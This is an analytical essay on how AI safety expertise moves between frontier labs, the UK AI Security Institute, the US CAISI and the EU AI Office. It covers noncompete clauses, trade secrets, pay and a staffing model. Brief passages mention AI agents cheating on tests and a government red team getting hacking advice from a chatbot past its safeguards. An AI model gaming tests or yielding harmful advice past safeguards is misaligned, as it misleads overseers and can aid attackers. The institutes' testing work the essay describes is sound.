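Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said that the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules, and his researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who wanted to publish. If so, the rules kept some knowledge out of journals but encouraged those who had it to leave. The evidence that the rules encouraged people to leave is thin. The five current and former staff who spoke to Nolan attributed the recent departures to rivals' cash offers, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale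 and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public. One former engineer said that people who had joined a research lab "suddenly" had to build products.

Hurd also sees more people leaving to start companies and taking friends with them. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, left with three other senior researchers to found a startup called Discovery Loop.

### Competing with money instead

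Labs in California can't make researchers wait before joining a competitor, so they rely on pay and equity to keep them. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI offered bonuses of more than $2 million, and extra equity of $20 million or more, to stop staff from joining Ilya Sutskever's startup, Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati still hired 20 former OpenAI colleagues before she announced her own startup, Thinking Machines Lab, in February 2025.

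By the summer of 2026, Thinking Machines had also lost four of its cofounders within a year. One of them, Lilian Weng, was reportedly returning to OpenAI. Barret Zoph left Thinking Machines in January, returned to OpenAI, and then left OpenAI again. Meta spent heavily on leading researchers for its superintelligence group, but Axios reports that several soon left, some of them for OpenAI. Google had paid more than $2 billion in a deal to hire Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, and part of his startup's team. He left for OpenAI in June 2026.

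A noncompete clause might keep such researchers longer, giving their colleagues more chance to learn from them, but figures from the investment firm SignalFire show no obvious retention advantage for DeepMind. In 2025 DeepMind had kept 78% of the people it had hired in the previous two years. OpenAI had kept 67% and Meta 64%, but Anthropic, which is based in a state where noncompete clauses are void, had kept 80%.

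### What someone who leaves may use

Even in California, people who change employers can't use their old employer's trade secrets, though they may use their general skill and experience. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

Safety know-how includes both general skill and information that belongs to the company. The suspicion that led an OpenAI researcher to count the words "goblin" and "gremlin" is general skill, while the training data and reward scores that confirmed it belong to the company. Knowledge of what failed is harder to classify. According to the official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most American state trade secret laws, a trade secret can include the results of expensive research proving that a process does not work. A safety researcher who tells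 a new employer "don't bother with that method, it makes the model worse" may be sharing experience or a secret, depending on how specific the advice is.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tested how far the law restricts hiring when it sued OpenAI. It accused OpenAI of poaching its staff and encouraging them to steal source code and other confidential information. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had not pointed to "any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who left for it at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

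xAI tried again with a revised complaint. Daily Journal's *OpenAI defeats xAI trade secrets case over recruiting presentation* (2026) reports that it concerned OpenAI's recruitment of one former xAI engineer. On June 15 Lin dismissed this version too and did not allow xAI to amend it again. As Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) summarises her reasoning, asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Unless a higher court reverses the decision, that ends xAI's case against OpenAI. xAI has also sued a former engineer who had planned to join OpenAI, and he denies wrongdoing, according to Konduparty (2026).

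The ruling gives employers in California some room to learn from recruits through ordinary conversation, but it doesn't protect someone who copies files. Sarah Tishler, a litigator quoted by Beck Reed Riden, says xAI needed to show that OpenAI had received and used its secrets. Apple's suit against OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work, may test this boundary further. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to question job candidates, which sounds more deliberate than asking about their past work.

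Under British law, a noncompete clause is unenforceable by default, but a court will uphold it if the employer shows that it is reasonable. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) says that courts would probably accept a clause of more than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances. DeepMind's longest reported clauses are at about that limit. Few employees find out whether their own clause is enforceable, because the loser in court usually pays the winner's costs. The paper estimates that about 5 million employees in Great Britain have a noncompete clause, typically for about six months.

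This may change soon. On October 9, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham pledged a law to ensure that noncompete clauses "will no longer be a barrier to hiring" for promising startups. He gave no timetable and did not define the law's scope (Ingham, 2026, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*). Finance and consulting groups want the government to adjust the clauses instead of abolishing them (Ingham, 2026). The autumn Budget offered employers little more clarity, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

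Britain's competition authority supports a ban on noncompete clauses for people who earn less than a set salary and a time limit on the clauses for everyone else, according to Taylor Wessing's *Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform options for non-compete clauses* (2026). Senior DeepMind researchers would almost certainly earn too much to benefit from the ban, so only the time limit would help them. Companies could replace noncompete clauses with long notice periods spent on garden leave, as Ward-Brennan (2026) predicts in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*. Inherent Labs, a startup founded by former DeepMind staff, asked the government to end that practice too, in an open letter signed by 20 founders, according to Sizov (2026), writing for InternetUA.

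### Evidence from Silicon Valley and Michigan

Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, argued that California's ban on noncompete clauses helps to explain Silicon Valley's success. The economic geographer AnnaLee Saxenian had attributed Silicon Valley's later lead over its 1970s rival, the cluster of technology firms along Route 128 near Boston, partly to a more open culture in which engineers changed jobs often and shared what they knew. Gilson thought the law had made this culture possible. Massachusetts enforced noncompete clauses, while California had refused to do so since 1872.

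Gilson also explained why trade-secret law does not have the same effect as a noncompete clause. An employer who relies on trade-secret law has to prove what the employee took, which is slow, expensive and especially difficult when the knowledge is tacit. With a noncompete clause, the employer only has to show where the person now works. He added that firms would be unlikely to give up these clauses voluntarily, even if all of them would gain from doing so, because each would prefer to hire freely from its rivals while keeping its own staff.

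Gilson compared two regions that also differed in their industries, universities and military funding, so his argument is more a plausible explanation than a test. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, found a better way to isolate the law's effect on job changes. Michigan had banned noncompete clauses since 1905, but in 1985 its legislature passed an antitrust law that repealed the ban, apparently by accident. Because the repeal was not a response to what inventors were doing, Marx and colleagues could treat it as a natural experiment.

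One study used patents to follow inventors between employers before and after 1985, when Michigan began enforcing noncompete clauses, and compared Michigan with states that still did not enforce them. It also allowed for changes in the car industry, which dominated Michigan's economy. Inventors in Michigan became 8.1% less likely to change jobs, relative to those in the other states. The fall was 15.4% for inventors with firm-specific skills and 16.2% for those who specialised in a narrow technical field.

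A safety researcher who knows one lab's models well resembles those specialists more than the average inventor. The estimates suggest that the clauses discourage a minority of moves, which is compatible with 60% of DeepMind's leavers joining three rivals. But patents record job changes imperfectly, as the studies of inventors who changed firms also found, and Michigan's employers did not necessarily pay people to wait. The study also measured only whether inventors moved, not what knowledge other firms missed when inventors stayed.

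Employers reasonably argue that if staff can leave at any time, a company has less reason to train them or share its secrets with them. The Department for Business and Trade cites a 2019 study in which moving from no enforcement of noncompetes to average enforcement was associated with 14% more training in new or better skills. It also cites a US government analysis, which estimated that a national ban on noncompetes would leave research spending unchanged or reduce it by up to about 8%, and predicted a large rise in patents. The department concludes that researchers still disagree about whether a ban would increase or reduce innovation.

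### How much a lab's secrets are worth

The case for restraints on AI researchers is stronger if a lab's lead depends on knowledge that its rivals lack. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much it does, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They explained each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with this equation:

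$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon.$$

Here $y$ is the score after allowing for lucky guesses, and $c$ is the computing power used in training. The progress shared by all developers in a period is $\delta_t$, a particular developer's lasting advantage is $\nu_j$, and the variation specific to the model is $\varepsilon$. Google's advantage was 0.627 and the estimate of $\beta_c$ was 0.789, so its models performed as if they had $10^{0.627/0.789}$, or about six, times as much computing power as a small developer's. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic were similar but uncertain enough to be consistent with no advantage.

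Mertens and colleagues then examined how models had improved in two ways. At the frontier, they compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They also compared the first model to score at least 15% with the smallest later model to do so. The table shows how much each factor contributed, in the units of the equation's left-hand side:

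| Factor | Best model, early to late | Smallest model scoring 15%, early to late |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| The developer's own advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Computing power explains all of the improvement at the frontier. Proprietary technique mattered much more for small models, where it helped a developer get the same score with a fiftieth of the computing power. But know-how alone did not guarantee a good result, since even within one company some models used computing power about 40 times more efficiently than others.

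These results weaken the claim that a rival can catch up with DeepMind just by hiring its staff, because the rival would also need enormous amounts of computing power. But Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI already have a lot of it, and a small difference in technique could decide which of two labs with similar resources is ahead. Across the groups of models that Mertens and colleagues examined, the developer's own advantage accounted for 14% to 34% of the variation in scores. They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and relied on outside estimates of the computing power behind some closed models. The broad pattern survived when they dropped those estimates, but the data are too old to show what drives progress in late 2026. The researchers also did not measure safety, so a lab's private safety methods could be worth much more or much less than its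 private methods for raising test scores.

### Whether safety work should be exempt

The best safety argument for restraints is that they slow the spread of knowledge about dangerous capabilities. A researcher who knows how to get strong performance from a small model could help an organisation that can't afford a large one. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that cheaper open models have often matched expensive private ones in less than a year. In the paper's calculations, developers of the cheaper models keep up partly because everyone shares the same improvements in algorithms. If labs kept more of those improvements secret, others would presumably catch up more slowly, and governments would have longer to prepare.

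Noncompete clauses are badly suited to this purpose. Most people who left DeepMind for a known destination joined rich companies already at the frontier, where technique adds the least beyond what computing power can do. Delaying them mainly protects Google's commercial position. A confidentiality duty lasting years would protect better against a careless or malicious employer than a noncompete clause that expires after 12 months.

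The same restraints also delay the transfer of safety know-how, and the harm falls partly on people outside both companies. If a DeepMind researcher could stop a rival's model from deceiving its users, those users would continue to be deceived until the researcher was free to help. Neither company has much reason to consider that harm when it writes or negotiates a contract. This is an argument for exempting safety researchers from noncompete clauses, but it would be hard to decide who qualifies.

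Suppose a researcher at DeepMind tests whether Gemini can help someone carry out a cyberattack. To do this well, she has to know how to draw out the model's most dangerous abilities, and she probably knows something about the training that produced them. If the law exempted anyone with "safety" in their job title from noncompete clauses, a rival could hire her for its safety team and move her to product development three months later. Employers could also change people's titles to keep them from qualifying. Exempting particular topics would work no better, since methods such as RLHF make models both safer and more useful.

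Basing the exemption on where the researcher is going would be easier. A safety institute or nonprofit evaluator doesn't sell a competing model, so it can use what the researcher knows without threatening the former employer's business. A clause that bars people only from joining competitors may already allow such a move. Garden leave during a notice period may not, because the researcher still works for the lab, so an exemption would have to cover that too. The duty to protect trade secrets could stay in force. The main drawback is that the exemption wouldn't cover moves between labs, where recruits can change how frontier models are trained.

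Relaxing the publication delay may be a better way to spread safety know-how than relaxing noncompete clauses. RLHF and debate both reached other organisations largely through publication, and an embargo delays every potential reader, whereas a noncompete clause delays one person. DeepMind could exempt papers about safety failures and their fixes from its six-month delay, and have a reviewer remove details that would help an attacker. Its managers would still have to decide what counts as a safety paper, but a mistake would affect one paper rather than someone's next job.

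## How the UK AI Security Institute was staffed from the labs

In June 2023 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had about 1,500 civil servants, one of whom was a frontier AI researcher. UK AISI developed within that department, so it almost certainly lacked safety know-how before it began hiring. How much of its know-how came from the labs is less clear, because many of the people who built the institute came from universities, the intelligence services and open-source software.

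### From one researcher to a hundred

Nitarshan Rajkumar, the lone researcher, had paused a PhD that April to join the department. In June the government launched a taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. After 11 weeks, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its researchers had "over 50 years of collective experience" at the frontier of AI, compared with Rajkumar's three. Some had worked at DeepMind or Microsoft, and others at smaller safety organisations such as Redwood Research. The government turned the taskforce into the institute in November.

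The team had 14 researchers that autumn, according to a parliamentary answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. It had 23 by February 2024 and over 30 by May (AI Security Institute, *Fourth progress report*, 2024). The institute's *Research Director* advert gave the size of the technical team as 100 in August 2025, and adverts in mid-2026 gave the figure as "over 100", so growth seems to have slowed.

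The early leaders cared more about experience than headcount. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, called cumulative years of frontier AI experience the institute's "core KPI", or main performance measure. He reported that the total rose from 150 to 168 years between November and January. If all 168 years belonged to the 23 researchers, they averaged just over seven each.

Such a total of years of experience shows that the institute was not hiring only beginners. It doesn't show where people got their experience, how recent it was, or whether they had trained models or studied them from outside. Eight people with one year each count the same as one person with eight. The total also grows as staff stay, so 23 people add almost four years in two months even if they learn nothing. And if a veteran teaches ten colleagues a skill and then leaves, the total falls although the institute still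 has the skill.

These were some of the main recruits:

| Recruit | Background | Role at the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Research director, then chief scientist |
| Jade Leung | Led OpenAI's governance team | Chief technology officer |
| Yarin Gal | University of Oxford | Research director |
| Chris Summerfield | University of Oxford; long-time collaborator of DeepMind | Research director |
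| Adam Beaumont | Chief AI officer at GCHQ, an intelligence agency | Interim director |
| J.J. Allaire | Open-source software | Led development of Inspect |
| Xander Davies | Harvard University | Leads a team that attacks models' safeguards |

Among the senior staff, only Irving and Leung came from frontier labs, and Leung worked on governance there. More junior staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, according to the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, which gives no numbers.

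The taskforce also drew on the lab experience of people it did not hire. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, sat on its advisory board. Heidy Khlaaf had led the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, before leading the taskforce's joint project with the security firm Trail of Bits. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, came on secondment to help design tests of AI's effects on society.

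### How the government competed for staff

Civil service jobs normally go to the winner of an open competition, which takes time. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying. The law lets the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, make exceptions to open competition. In 2024 it began giving the institute "class approvals", which set conditions for a type of job in advance, so the institute did not need permission for each hire. Candidates still had several technical and behavioural interviews.

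The institute also pays more than the usual civil service scale by adding a "technical talent allowance" to the base salary. Staff can spend the allowance as they like, but the employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* advert gave these figures in August 2026:

| Level | Total salary | Base | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
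| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

At level 7 the pension contribution adds about £21,600. A job studying whether models hide their reasoning, which required hands-on research experience with language models, was likely to pay at level 4. In 2024 the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, advertised the same totals for levels 4 to 6. Base salaries have since risen, but the allowance has fallen by the same amount, so only the pension has improved.

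Labs pay far more than the institute. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article, reports that many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a government "tour of duty". At the article's conversion of £145,000 to about $195,000, one of the $2 million retention bonuses OpenAI reportedly offered would equal about ten years' pay at the institute's top level. Labs offer such sums to people they are desperate to keep, so the gap is probably smaller for a recent graduate. Even so, an institute that pays this much less will mostly attract people who care about its mission, can afford the loss, or have not yet had a large offer.

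Visas are less of an obstacle, because the AI Security Institute can hire almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor a visa, according to its *Careers* page. Security vetting is harder for newcomers to Britain, since the lower levels usually require at least two years of recent residence there and the highest usually requires ten. Not every job needs vetting, but a researcher who arrives from a lab in San Francisco may have to wait to work on the most sensitive projects, and some of what they know about the lab will be out of date by then.

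In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, where it hoped to hire people who would not move to London. Its careers page now lists offices only in Britain. Also in May 2024, Britain and Canada agreed to create secondment routes between their institutes. The UK institute lists an earlier agreement with the United States that allowed for "expert talent transfers". None of the three governments seems to have published how many people moved under these agreements.

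The institute can also replace some of the resources that researchers lose when they leave a lab. Its *About* page lists a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to a British computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. Companies let it test unreleased models, and some show it the models' written reasoning. The institute says it has "privileged access to their development approaches", but The Star reports that its researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained. Both could be true if companies describe their methods only in general terms. In that case, recruits from the labs may be the institute's best source on how labs work in practice, though their duty of confidentiality limits what they can share.

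Labs give the institute access to their models voluntarily. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked labs to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days. Until then, the staff could not have tested the withheld models, whatever their lab experience.

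### Whether lab experience changed the work

The institute was testing unreleased models within months of its founding. Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* reports that it had evaluated 16 models by November 2024. In May 2024, the institute's own AI agents ranked among the top three entries on GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants. Doing well on GAIA requires getting strong performance out of a model someone else trained, as does testing for dangerous capabilities. But the announcement does not name the people who built the agents. The institute also gained money, political backing and access to models while it was recruiting, so its rapid progress can't be credited to lab experience alone.

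The institute's attacks on AI safeguards suggest lab experience is not always necessary. The Star reports that Davies, who joined after Harvard, leads a team that took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Attackers can practise on public models and tell at once whether they have succeeded, though Davies may also have learned a lot from colleagues who had worked at labs.

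Lab experience is more likely to matter when the institute reviews a company's safety argument. Its Model Transparency team, which Irving advised, examines labs' risk assessments and safety cases before the labs decide whether to release a model. A former lab researcher may know which checks the company's staff could easily have run but left out. The team's job advert lists "good research taste" and an ability to "poke holes in safety claims", which are close to the unwritten judgement that labs value, but it does not list previous work at a lab. The institute has published no comparison between reviews by former lab staff and reviews by others.

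Senior recruits from labs also helped the institute hire, which was valuable apart from anything they taught their colleagues. Hogarth recalls that when he and Rajkumar were first recruiting, one candidate doubted that they would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". When Irving did join, Hogarth's announcement invited researchers to apply if they wanted to work with Irving, Leung, Summerfield or Gal.

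### Inspect

J.J. Allaire, whose earlier career was outside the labs, led the development of the institute's most widely used product, Inspect, which is software for testing AI models. Before joining the institute, he worked on popular open-source projects including RStudio, a program for writing statistical code, and Quarto, which turns code and text into documents. *Case Study* (Allaire, 2024) describes Inspect as shared infrastructure for researchers, governments and AI companies.

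Inspect provides standard code for sending tasks to a model, giving it tools, keeping it contained, scoring the results and recording what happened. Without such software, every team has to write this code itself. With Inspect, a second team can rerun the first team's test on another model and get a log in the same format. The institute released it in May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it.

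By that November, other governments and some leading AI developers were using Inspect, according to Ilott and Leung. More than 240 people have since contributed to the code. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains over 200 ready-made tests, and Manifund's *Inspect Evals* names CAISI and METR among its users. METR has also built an evaluation platform on Inspect.

Apollo Research had already written its own software and run tens of thousands of test samples with it. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains the switch. Converting tests for partners who used other software had been painful, and Apollo expected Inspect to gain features that would take months to build in-house. It worried about spending weeks on the switch and losing control over the design, but after a three-month trial it decided that the benefits were greater.

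During the trial, Apollo's staff often got answers from Allaire's team within minutes or hours, and some features they asked for arrived the next morning. They had the code and could have worked alone, but quick help made it easier to trust the software. The laboratory that telephoned the people who wrote a published laser guide had done much the same, and nobody had to change employer in either case.

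Inspect left out some of what its users needed. In June 2026 the institute published a guide to the surrounding systems, such as safe places to run untrusted code and ways to track the cost of queries. The institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* calls this work "rarely documented" and says that every serious evaluation team had been developing it from scratch. Teams could have written down what they knew earlier, but they rarely did, so each new team had to hire someone who knew how to do the work, ask for help or repeat it.

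A new institute with the software and a guide still has to decide which risks to test and judge whether a surprising score is real. The maintainers of Inspect Evals now accept code only from contributors they have approved in advance. They ask anyone else who finds a fault to upload the test logs so they can work out the cause. An organisation can therefore use the tests without being able to repair them.

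Allaire has since founded Meridian Labs, the firm behind Inspect Scout, and a London nonprofit now maintains the test collection, according to Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals*. METR and Apollo can keep using Inspect whatever happens to its original team.

### Paying for research elsewhere

The institute also pays for research by people who do not want to join it. According to the institute's *Chief Research Officer* advert, its Alignment Project has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams around the world. That is about £450,000 per team. An earlier programme on making society more resilient to AI gave 20 recipients up to £200,000 each.

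A grant avoids the problems of pay, vetting and relocation, and the researcher keeps their own team and equipment. But most of the skill stays with the grant holder. The institute gets the results and whatever its staff learn from talking to the researchers. It needs people who can tell a promising proposal from a weak one, but much of the team that ran the Alignment Project left with Irving to start Resolution.

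Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue against the institute becoming a research funder, because its technical staff are scarce and should do work that only they can do. This is a reasonable worry, though choosing and advising 60 teams may take less staff time than doing the same research. An institute with a generous budget and a salary limit can also expand its grants more easily than its staff.

### Departures

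People began leaving early. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who helped set up the taskforce, returned to academia after six months. The taskforce announced Rumman Chowdhury as a research director in October 2023, but she had left by February 2024 to focus on other projects. Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).

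Some staff who left later went to nonprofits. Irving and several colleagues founded one. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser on AI risk, now manages research programmes at another, the Constellation Institute. At least one researcher, Tomek Korbak, went to a frontier lab, OpenAI. These moves can spread knowledge of how a government tests models, much as the original recruits brought in knowledge of how labs build them.

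The leadership changed almost completely in 2026. The careers page lists Irving and Gal as former staff. Leung gave up her full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons, became vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Beaumont is no longer interim director. De Zoete and Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as the directors. Leung can still advise her successors, which should preserve some of her knowledge of why the institute made particular choices.

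The institute has not published the share of technical staff who leave each year. Public announcements are a poor substitute because they mostly cover senior people. Contracts give a better idea of how long the institute expected people to stay. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 people whom the institute appointed without open competition in 2025, including its heads of testing and alignment. All 15 appointments were temporary and lasted 24 months. DSIT's *Response* to a request about such appointments also describes some of the institute's technical hires as short-term.

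If everyone had a two-year contract and nobody renewed, about half the staff would leave each year. The true share is probably lower, since the institute can extend contracts or make jobs permanent. But it would still need to keep hiring to stay the same size, and in late 2026 its careers page listed no open technical jobs.

### A staffing example with invented numbers

Suppose an institute wants staff who know how frontier labs currently work. Each year it hires $h$ people who have recently worked at one. Of those whose knowledge is current, a share $q$ leave during the year, and another share $d$ stay but fall out of date. If $N$ people have current knowledge now, next year's number is

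$$N_{\text{next}} = N + h - qN - dN.$$

The number stops changing when the people hired exactly replace those lost, so that $h = (q + d)N$. The steady number is therefore

$$N = \frac{h}{q + d}.$$

With the invented values $h = 10$, $q = 0.3$ and $d = 0.5$, the steady number is $10/0.8 = 12.5$. An institute that starts with nobody has 10 such people after the first year, 12 after the second and 12.4 after the third. After that, hiring ten people a year only keeps the number where it is.

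The institute would employ many more people who had once worked at a lab. If staff whose knowledge is out of date leave at the same rate as the others, the number of former lab employees settles at $h/q = 10/0.3$, or about 33. Fewer than 13 of them would know how labs work today, but a count of former lab employees or a total of their years of experience would include all 33.

The table shows what happens if the institute changes one number at a time:

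| Change | Steady number with current knowledge |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| Hire twice as many people ($h = 20$) | 25.0 |
| Halve the share who leave ($q = 0.15$) | 15.4 |
| Halve the share who fall out of date ($d = 0.25$) | 18.2 |

Doubling recruitment helps most. It would eventually add about 33 staff, at a cost of around £5.6 million a year, or 8% of UK AISI's budget, if each received its top salary with pension. So the main difficulty would be finding ten more suitable people a year who would accept that salary.

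Keeping people's knowledge current is the next best option, and it may be easier. Staff could work on joint tests with labs, study unreleased models or go to a lab on secondment, though each of these needs a company's cooperation. Persuading people to stay helps least, because most people's knowledge would still go out of date. Even if nobody left, the number of staff with current knowledge would level off at only 20.

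Retention matters more for knowledge that lasts, such as the ability to spot a broken test. If $d$ were 0.1, the steady number would be 25. Halving departures would raise it to 40, and halving $d$ only to 28.6. An institute that mainly wants good judgement should therefore try harder to keep its staff than one that wants recent news from the labs.

The formula also leaves out colleagues who learn from recruits. Suppose each person with current knowledge brings $t$ colleagues up to date in a year, and those colleagues then leave or fall out of date at the same rates as everyone else. The steady number becomes

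$$N = \frac{h}{q + d - t}.$$

With $t = 0.2$, it rises from 12.5 to 16.7. With $t = 0.4$, it reaches 25, the same as if the institute doubled recruitment. In practice, the number of colleagues able to learn limits this gain, and teaching takes experts away from other work. The patent studies also give reason not to assume that $t$ is large, since a recruit's colleagues often made little use of the recruit's ideas.

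The formula also doesn't account for differences between experts or for people who attract other recruits, as Irving seems to have done. It assumes people leave at a steady rate, but people who work together often leave together. Losing three people from three teams has the same effect on $N$ as losing all three members of one team, but the second loss may leave nobody who can do that team's work.

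## Regulators who come from the companies they oversee and return to them

Britain's institute hired people from the labs and has since lost some staff to them. Its American counterpart has done the same with less money and much less stable leadership. Critics of regulators use the term "revolving door" for this movement of staff between an agency and the companies it oversees. It can bring know-how into government, but officials who hope to work for a company have a reason to please it.

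### The American institute

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency best known for measurement. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been an economic adviser at the White House. Paul Christiano became the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. He had worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became METR, so he knew how both a lab and an outside evaluator worked.

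NIST had many experts in measurement but probably few people who had trained or tested a frontier model. NIST says its staff have since evaluated several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. They have also written about how AI agents cheat on tests. Skill in testing these models seems to have spread beyond Christiano, but he still advises the institute, so its record doesn't show how well his colleagues would have managed without him.

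Kelly left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic to lead its work on socially beneficial uses of AI. She probably brought the company more knowledge of government than of how to test models.

That month Mills reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs. Fortune (2025) put the planned cuts at up to 500 of about 3,400 staff. Probationary employees are mostly recent hires, and the institute, then 15 months old, had few longer-serving staff. The cuts would have fallen hardest on the experts the government had just recruited. NIST as a whole has since lost more than 700 positions through resignations and other departures, according to CyberScoop.

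In June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The administration has since renamed it again, using its own term for AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and compares American models with foreign ones. It also opposes "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The centre would still have plenty of work for someone hired to test whether a model can help build a weapon, but it might offer less support to someone who wanted to study more speculative risks.

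In 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns as the new director. Burns was first author of the weak-to-strong paper and a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. The department replaced him with Chris Fall before he had finished joining (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*), saying only that it wanted to go in a different direction. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, so Burns's last job may have counted against him, but nobody has confirmed this.

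Fall had led the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a research nonprofit, according to MeriTalk. He resigned in July, after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that the centre still had no permanent head.

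The centre has very little money for its task. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates the centre's operating budget at $15 million, made up of a $10 million appropriation and part of a loan. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for technical staff, which is the top of the ordinary federal scale and almost exactly what the British institute pays at its highest level. With overheads, each employee would cost about $350,000, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing power.

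The administration has asked for $27 million for the centre for 2027. IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to do everything the government has assigned it. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had advanced his bill to give the centre a basis in law. A legal basis could make the centre harder to abolish, but it wouldn't stop directors from leaving.

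Political pressure may also affect what the centre finds, or at least what the public learns of its findings. A June letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) mentioned reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. The centre has continued to issue guidance, including a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks. ABC News also reports that the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. A centre with no permanent director may find it as hard to resist pressure from its own government as to avoid favouring companies, which is the usual worry about a revolving door.

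### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office in Brussels has much stronger powers than the American centre. It oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them. The office therefore needs people who can tell whether a company's safety evidence is sound.

In 2025 the Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, but they included lawyers, economists and policy officials as well as technical specialists. The office has hired many of its specialists on fixed-term contracts. Unlike Britain's institute, EU institutions generally recruit only EU citizens, which rules out most Americans and, since Brexit, most of the British researchers at DeepMind. Selection is also slow and salaries are far below those at the labs. Together, these constraints leave the office quite a small group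 of people from which to recruit experts.

A lenient official in Brussels could save a company far more money than one at NIST could. But a reassuring test result from the American centre may still help a company win government customers or avoid new laws.

### Two theories of the revolving door

Under one theory, officials go easy on companies that might hire them. Under another, they work harder and enforce the rules more strictly to show future employers how much they know. The economists Yeon-Koo Che and David Salant developed versions of the second theory in 1995.

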